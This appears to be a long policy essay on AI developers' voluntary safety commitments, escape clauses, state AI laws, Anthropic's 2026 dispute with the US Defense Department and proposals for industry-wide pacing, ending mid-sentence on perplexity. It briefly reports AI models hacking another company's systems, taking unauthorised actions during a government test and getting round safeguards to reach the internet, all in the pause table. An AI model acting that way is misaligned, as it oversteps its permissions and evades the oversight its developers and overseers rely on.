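Most public accusations of a breach have been about missing documents. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public in March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later. It said that the first release had been experimental and that it had tested the model. That August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers had examined the model.

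In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so did not need a separate report.

Both replies depend on how the company classified its own model. Google's users could use the "experimental" version during those three weeks, so they were exposed to any danger it posed. OpenAI had a better case, because it already offered more capable models. Neither episode shows that a company released a model it had found to be dangerous, which would be a much more serious breach.

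Anthropic is unusual in having reported its own lapses. Its public history of its safety policy includes a 2024 review of the policy's first year (Anthropic, 2026). According to the review, the company had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then openly relaxed the rule it had broken, extending the interval between tests to six months, partly because the old deadline had led to rushed work.

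### When a rival is careless

Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor does not match them. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it might lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

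Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is looser. In it, the company recommends some protections for the whole industry, because they do little good if only one company adopts them, and warns that Google's own adoption may depend on what others do. Meta's February 2025 framework defines danger by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Meta's model can't uniquely enable one if a rival has already released an equally capable model, so Meta's obligations may shrink without anyone invoking an exception.

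OpenAI's clause comes closest to a proper escape clause, because using it requires a public admission. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions, and it loses nothing by using the clause except perhaps some of its reputation.

Clauses like these could lower standards across the industry even if every company kept to its own. Suppose three developers block 95%, 90% and 70% of requests for help with a biological weapon. The first two decide that their extra strictness achieves little while the third is so lax, and both lower their rates to 75%. The third then drops to 65%, which looks no worse beside its competitors than 70% did. Now the first two can drop to 70% and still be stricter. Stelling and colleagues warn of this kind of collective weakening. OpenAI's condition about overall risk might prevent it, but only if the company considers how its decision affects the others.

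### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarizes the policy as a promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If its models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved, Anthropic would have to pause.

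Anthropic's policy matched levels of danger with levels of protection. If a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, for example, the company would need better filters against misuse and better security against theft. Anthropic defined the early levels in detail but left the later ones largely undefined, hoping to fill them in when it knew more.

The policy worked reasonably well at first. In its review, Anthropic (2026) credited the policy with pushing the company to develop filters for dangerous requests. The stronger protections took effect in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. If Anthropic's example prompted them, its promise had benefits well beyond its own models.

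Anthropic narrowed the required security protections in the month that it first applied them. Under the earlier wording, its security had to withstand every insider except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. A revised footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger came from users who tricked it into giving harmful answers. That may be right, but the company lowered its own standard just before it had to meet it.

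### The release of February 2026

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the policy's next threshold, for automating AI research. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, dropping its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did.

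Anthropic gave three reasons. The first was that its tests could no longer show whether a model was dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic couldn't show that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, and ambiguous results were unlikely to persuade anyone.

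Anthropic also complained that the US government had put competitiveness ahead of safety. It said that one company might be unable to build some of the later safeguards, citing RAND's judgement that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes the argument most fully, citing a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

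Anthropic dropped the original promise before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word, so nobody knows whether it would have paused. In the terms used for sanctions and ransoms, this was an open release rather than a breach.

A footnote in the 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's old policy allowed the company to consider lowering its safeguards if another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. It could have kept its promise and waited to see whether it needed this exception. But the exception would not have helped if every developer was careful and Anthropic still couldn't build the required security.

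### Whether Anthropic should have kept it

Anthropic's best defence is that a promise it did not expect to keep would have misled people. Governments and competitors might have relied on a pause that was never going to happen. The company also considered defining the later safeguards so weakly that it was sure to meet them, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Announcing a weaker promise, with reasons, is more honest than either option.

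The argument that a lone pause would make the world less safe is harder to judge because it depends on how much the pause would increase the risk from rivals. Suppose a careful developer's next model would add 2 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, and a pause would send its customers and researchers to two rivals. If the risk from each rival then rises by half a point, the pause reduces the total risk by 1 point. If it rises by 1.5 points, the pause increases the total by 1 point. Anthropic offered no estimate of this kind. The argument is stronger against an open-ended pause than against one of a few weeks, because a long pause is more likely to drive customers away.

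Critics can reply that people had relied on the promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), unintentionally supports this point. He writes that the company has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic. An employee who chose Anthropic in 2024 because it promised to pause could not get those two years back when the company withdrew the promise. The public and policymakers who had treated the promise as a reason to trust Anthropic also received nothing in return.

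The timing also counts against Anthropic. A promise to stop at a threshold is most useful when the threshold is close, and Anthropic withdrew its promise when it could no longer confidently say that its models were below the threshold. A kidnapper who saw a government abandon its no-concessions policy during a negotiation would conclude that the government gives in under pressure. Competitors may have concluded something similar about Anthropic, although OpenAI and Google had written their own release clauses before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

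On balance, the defence is a better argument for changing the promise than for changing it so much. Anthropic had good reason to doubt that it could meet an undefined security standard alone, but that doubt did not require it to give up its commitment to pause unilaterally in every case where competitors were close behind.

### What would still require a delay

Appendix A of version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, contains what remains of the promise. Version 3.0 already had a similar appendix. On 6 November, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, still described the July policy as the latest.

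The appendix sets out three scenarios. A "highly capable" model is one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research.

| Scenario | Evidence that triggers it | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it can do so or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
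| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that all competitors who have, or will soon have, such a model can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it can do so |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

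The first scenario requires Anthropic to delay only while it has a clear lead. Delay does the company the least harm then, because it can wait without being overtaken. In terms of the earlier inequality, Anthropic has promised to refuse when its net loss from refusing is small.

The commitment in the second scenario is conditional, and one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all about to finish highly capable models, and only one of the competitors can show that its model is safe. The first scenario doesn't apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second doesn't apply because one competitor is careless. Under the third, Anthropic might have to try to copy a safeguard from the careful competitor, but it would have no duty to wait and could keep developing its model in the meantime.

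Uncertainty has the same effect. Companies keep their unreleased models secret, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is close, or strong evidence that everybody else is safe. It admits that it will often not know whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. If several developers adopted the second commitment, each could wait for the others to prove they are safe first.

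Since April, Anthropic's policy has stated explicitly that the company can still choose to pause, and version 3.4 adds that it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. This leaves Anthropic free to refuse but gives competitors little to rely on.

Anthropic must meet small procedural requirements to go ahead in a dangerous situation. If it thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and justifies continuing partly on the grounds that competitors would create the risk anyway, it has to publish a comparison with those competitors and describe its efforts to encourage regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve. These requirements make the excuse harder to use quietly, but they don't compensate anyone for the added risk.

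### The threshold in November 2026

The threshold for automated research is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing much of the research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Version 3.4 illustrates doubling with "effective scaleup", a combined measure of computing power and efficiency. If the normal rate is a ninefold increase in a year, the doubled rate is 81-fold, because two years of progress fit into one.

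*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was not certain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned only that model.

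METR, an outside evaluator, had already questioned whether Anthropic was recognising the threshold in time. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied progress at 1.97 times the normal rate. In the example above, that rate would produce a 76-fold increase instead of an 81-fold one. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, read the published evidence and concluded that they had.

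A pledge that depends on such a fine distinction is hard for outsiders to check, and competition makes it harder. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic's data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave those developers unable to tell whether the threshold in Anthropic's promise has been reached.

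Before February 2026, the policy also required safeguards if AI progress reached a threshold of "dramatic acceleration", and Anthropic would probably have had to pause until they were ready. Under version 3.4, Anthropic instead plans to record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for threats, test its models more thoroughly for dangerous goals, and pursue ambitious security research. It must also send its report on a model that meets the threshold to an outside reviewer if the public version leaves out important information about risk.

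Anthropic has carried out some of these plans. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological-weapons filters and compared the system's findings with those of outside testers. Anthropic counted this goal as completed in October, nearly three months early. But Anthropic grades itself on the roadmap's goals and may change them, and missing one does not oblige it to stop.

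### Companies that paused alone

In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI delayed some of their work without a binding agreement between them:

| When | Company | What it delayed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training, for two weeks | Its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company |
| Summer | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Two incidents, including unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 during a British government test |
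| September | OpenAI | Training of its most powerful models | An internal model had got round safeguards to reach the internet |
| November | Anthropic | Training of its next model, by at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model follows human intentions and values |

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the summer pauses, and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes the later two. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei has also said Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months.

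The November delay stands out because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 7% when the market opened. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to ruin the company, though one morning's trading doesn't show that it cost the company nothing.

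These pauses weaken the idea that competition prevents a leading company from stopping alone. They do not refute Anthropic's argument for rewriting its policy, because the old promise could have required the company to pause for years while trying to build security that RAND thought impossible. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) said of the two companies that "neither is stopping".

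Competitors can also learn little from the pauses about the next one. Neither Nolan nor Lotz connects the November delay with Appendix A, and Amodei presented it as Anthropic's own initiative. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the summer pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", instead of each company deciding for itself when to slow down.

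Anthropic seems to agree that it can't do much more by itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as a refusal to slow down alone, apart from accepting outside evaluators. He also reads it as a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it manages to use AI to build better AI. The six-week delay, announced a month later, went somewhat further than Mowshowitz had expected. But when Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, Anthropic adopted only a 14-day trial period for itself. The full waiting period would depend on a law or a joint plan.

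### What state laws make enforceable

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a legal penalty for breaking some of these promises. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

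SB 53 does not specify how much risk is too much or when a company must pause. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes it riskier for a company to break a commitment secretly, but still allows it to drop the commitment openly. If Anthropic's original promise had been in a framework under the law, the company could still have withdrawn it by publishing an explanation, much as it did in February.

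Anthropic also keeps its voluntary policy separate from its legal obligations. It uses a different document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet requirements such as California's. If Anthropic ignored Appendix A, California might have no case unless a court treated the voluntary policy as part of the legal framework or found that Anthropic had misled the public about its risks.

The fine is also small. SB 53's strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum fine for one violation. Repeated violations or bad publicity could cost far more, but the fine alone would not deter a company that expected a large profit from an early release. The law may also encourage vague promises, because a company that writes "may consider pausing" is harder to fine than one that writes "will pause".

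New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria.

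An Illinois law goes furthest towards checking whether companies keep their written commitments. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that large developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028. An auditor with access to a company's records could settle some of the questions that Wang and colleagues left open, such as whether a company that publishes nothing about protecting its model weights is protecting them.

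## One AI company's refusal under government pressure

A government can punish an AI company for refusing to drop its limits, just as state laws can punish one for breaking its safety commitments. In February 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic three days to remove two restrictions on military use of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut the company off from federal agencies and military contractors.

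Anthropic's restrictions predated the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the company's terms for the military had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The order records that the department nevertheless granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

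That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's new AI platform. The department told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

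### Why Anthropic excluded the two uses

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI systems could not yet be trusted to power deadly weapons without a human in ultimate control, DW reported. That objection could weaken as the technology improves.

On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for what AI can do. Suppose an agency may lawfully buy phone-location and purchase records and read public social media posts. Its analysts might have time to combine these for a few hundred suspects, but with an AI model the agency could do it for everyone in the country without breaking any law. "All lawful uses" would then include the surveillance Anthropic wanted to rule out.

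The department considered the restrictions unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. If so, accepting them would have made little practical difference to the department. But the department can rewrite its own policies without Anthropic's consent, which it would need to change a contract.

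Anthropic could not have enforced the contract's restrictions by itself, so it depended on the department to follow them. The company couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model that the department was already running.

### The deadline and the penalties

Officials had threatened Anthropic before they set a deadline. "We are going to make sure they pay a price," one told Axios, according to Scientific American.

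Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a "supply chain risk", meaning a supplier through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, and stop it from working with other agencies or the department's partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the label implied Anthropic was a danger, while using the Act implied it was essential to national security.

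| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Amodei says Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth announces the supply chain label and a boycott by military contractors |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives the formal designation |
| 5 March | The department orders its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
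| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and Washington, D.C. |
| 26 March | Lin suspends the measures challenged in California |
| 8 April | The Washington appeals court refuses to suspend a second designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules against the government |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the second designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

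Trump posted his order at 3:47 p.m., before the deadline. Hegseth's announcement went beyond ending a contract and barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. A company that made army boots, for example, could not have used Claude to run its payroll. The United States had put similar pressure on foreign companies with its 1996 sanctions laws.

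Negotiations continued after the formal designation. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, Michael had written the memo that justified calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat.

### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had designated it under two different laws.

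In California, Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand and gone beyond what the law on supply chain risks allows. The government's only justification was a four-page memo in which Michael complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

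The Washington appeals court, which was considering a 2018 law on supply chain security, reached the opposite conclusion about the government's motive. The majority thought the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block authorised military work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

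Katsas had some evidence for that fear, since Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had examined one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found it unpersuasive as evidence. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but Lin has ruled the wider boycott unlawful. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the Washington ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending in late November. In *The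 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018.

### The other suppliers

At the February meeting, Hegseth said that the department had many other suppliers and that none of them had raised the same concerns as Anthropic. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, in December 2025, and OpenAI's ChatGPT followed. In January, Hegseth announced that xAI's Grok would be added too.

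OpenAI and xAI accepted the department's demands, Canadian Lawyer reports. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly lacked the constraints that Anthropic had sought, though OpenAI and the department had agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei, who was not a neutral judge, dismissed the layer as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. After the memo leaked, he apologised for it in a statement from Anthropic. Hegseth's January order also applied to Google's future contracts, so they should contain the "any lawful use" clause.

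Employees of several AI companies signed an open letter asking their employers to take a common position, but the companies did not. Some employees then supported Anthropic in court. Thirty-eight people from major AI companies told Judge Lin that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. In Washington, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief "in their personal capacities" on 13 March, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A brief lets employees criticise the government's treatment of a competitor without requiring their own company to give up any work.

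As with sanctions, other suppliers could provide what one refused to. By September, about seven months after the deadline, the department was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other companies' models, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Anthropic had withheld Claude from the two excluded uses, but the military could still use models whose suppliers had accepted its terms. It is not publicly known whether the military has used those models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

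Anthropic was harder to replace in cybersecurity. In April it briefed officials on Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive work, and Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together. Journalists reported at the time that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos. The government evidently still wanted some of Anthropic's products, which gave the company more bargaining power than the blacklist suggests.

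### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's case rests on democratic control. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance, but not Amodei. If every supplier wrote its own rules of war, commanders would have to check dozens of private policies before an operation.

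Another worry is that a commander under missile attack may not have time to ask Anthropic for an exception to one of its limits. Michael testified that the company's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would need to call in real time to get one. Anthropic has denied wanting any role in operational decisions, and it told the department before the blacklisting that it had no objection to an operation one of its executives had reportedly questioned. But a supplier that can grant exceptions can also refuse to, and Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for the military.

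These are good reasons for the department to stop buying Claude, and perhaps to keep it out of weapons that contractors build, but they don't justify the boycott. Declining to sell something is different from commanding the army, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. Elected officials could still pursue any lawful policy with another company's model, without stopping a boot manufacturer from using Claude.

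The argument from democracy is also weaker where technology has moved faster than the law. If legislators have never considered AI surveillance of a whole population, its legality is weak evidence that voters approve of it. Congress could settle the question by permitting or banning the practice, which would be better than leaving it to a contract.

### What the refusal cost and gained

The lost contract was small for Anthropic, worth at most about $100 million a year, or 0.3% of the roughly $33 billion in revenue the company has reported so far in 2026. But Anthropic told the California court that the threatened penalties could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" if all the measures stood. A loss of $3 billion, for example, would be 30 times the contract's yearly value.

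Lin's injunction came 27 days after the announcements and prevented much of that loss. A ransomware victim cannot ask a judge to suspend the attacker's threat. But Anthropic could not count on winning in court when it refused, so the pressure it faced in February was greater than its eventual losses suggest.

Some of the damage happened anyway. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. The investment firm 1789 Capital, which is associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment in Anthropic worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's loss was smaller than that amount, since it could raise the money elsewhere.

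The refusal also brought Anthropic favourable attention. Amodei told employees that the public and the media "see us as the heroes" and that the company's app was second in the App Store. In April, the Washington appeals court cited this as evidence that Anthropic might have gained financially (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The court also cited Amodei's public assurance that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected. He had good reason to reassure customers, but doing so made it harder for his lawyers to show that the company needed urgent help.

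An app ranking doesn't measure how many new users stayed or paid. The effect on recruitment is even less certain. Amodei credits responsible practices with attracting recruits, and he may count this refusal among them, but he has given no figure for its effect. The refusal plainly did not ruin Anthropic, which was worth more than $1.5 trillion by November, though its new models probably did far more for its value than the dispute.

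### How good a test it was

Few cases in AI meet the conditions for a fair test as well as this one. Hegseth made a specific demand with a deadline and a penalty, and Anthropic publicly refused before the deadline. The case is weaker as a test of joint pledges, because Anthropic had put the two limits in its own terms and had promised no competitor that it would keep them. It could have dropped them without breaching a joint pledge, so its position was closer to that of a government with its own no-concessions policy.

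OpenAI and xAI faced the same demand and accepted it, which makes them a rough comparison for Anthropic. But Anthropic may have had more to lose by giving in. It told the court that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and employees and customers who had chosen it for its caution might have left.

In the same month, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, arguing in part that less careful companies would go ahead anyway. The same argument applied equally to military contracts, but Anthropic still refused, possibly because the two exclusions left it free to keep building more capable models, while a long pause could have made it lose its place among the leading developers.

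## Proposals for AI companies to slow down together

Anthropic's argument against pausing alone would be much weaker if the other companies agreed to slow down too. During 2026, AI company employees, chief executives and state legislators proposed ways to arrange this. Most called it "pacing", to distinguish slower progress from a complete stop.

### The employees' statement of July

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

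The statement is not binding. Its signers wanted the option to slow down to exist if they later needed it, but they did not promise to slow down or ask their employers to. Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the companies want a neutral, government-backed way to check that a slowdown is happening and to hold everyone to the same rules.

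Support varied between companies. On the first evening the list included 546 people from Anthropic (about 9.8% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3.3%) and 199 from Google (about 1.9%), according to figures in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. No employees of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were on the list.

### Two requests in September

On 3 September, five legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California, including Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, made a more specific request. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called on frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate it themselves, and independent third parties would be able to verify it. The legislators let the companies decide how much to slow down and what would happen to one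 that didn't. The statement had no legal force, and the legislators presented the framework as an addition to government action, which they expected to move more slowly than the technology.

Less than two weeks later, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Second, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI. Third, the United States would seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei wrote in November that evaluators had begun work there.

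OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Musk both welcomed Amodei's essay, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, did too. Hassabis had already said he wanted a body to review models before launch. These responses did not commit any of their companies to a delay.

### The accord that companies did sign

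On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and reports that the White House was considering turning the voluntary accord into binding regulation.

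In the accord, the companies jointly pledge to check AI systems but do not promise to build them more slowly. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Altman has since pointed out that the companies also agreed to establish safety standards, and he hopes to use that promise to start a discussion of common limits.

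By early December, no group of companies had announced a signed agreement to slow down. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman walked OpenAI's employees through three proposals the industry had discussed. It predicts that the company will find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree.

### Two plans on the same day

On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law and OpenAI proposed an agreement between companies.

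Amodei based the law on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

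If Congress passed such a law, it would bind frontier developers that had never agreed to slow down. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the law's chances may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses, although the White House could still oppose it. Terry (2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

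OpenAI's proposal, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, would have AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and raise those limits as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. Altman and Brockman wrote that every frontier developer should be willing to give up superintelligence rather than surrender human control.

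Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future* as a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". That goes too far, because a limit that rises over time can still hold a company back for months, provided somebody sets the first one.

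The table compares the proposals and the accord.

| Proposal | Who is bound | Who detects a breach | Penalty | Help for the company that loses most | Who can substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Nobody | – | – | – | – |
| Legislators' letter, 3 September | Nobody until companies agree on a framework | Independent third parties | Left to the companies | Left to the companies | Any developer that stays out |
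| Amodei's three steps, September | Anthropic, to admit evaluators | Embedded evaluators | Damage to its reputation | None | – (no delay promised) |
| White House accord, 29 September | Six companies, voluntarily | Auditors and company boards | None in law | None reported | – (no delay promised) |
| Amodei's law, 30 November | US frontier developers, if Congress passes it | Testers, auditors and embedded evaluators | Government could block training | Domestic rivals wait too | Foreign developers |
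| OpenAI's limits, 30 November | Companies that agree to them | Not named | Not named | Other members wait too | Companies that do not agree |

A joint slowdown would help a company mainly by making its competitors wait too. This would protect a cautious company from losing customers to others in the agreement, but it would do less for one that has borrowed heavily and needs a new model to repay its lenders.

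### Perplexity as a limit

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to tell when a company has reached a limit. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to guess the next word or part of a word in a text. It gives each possible fragment a probability.

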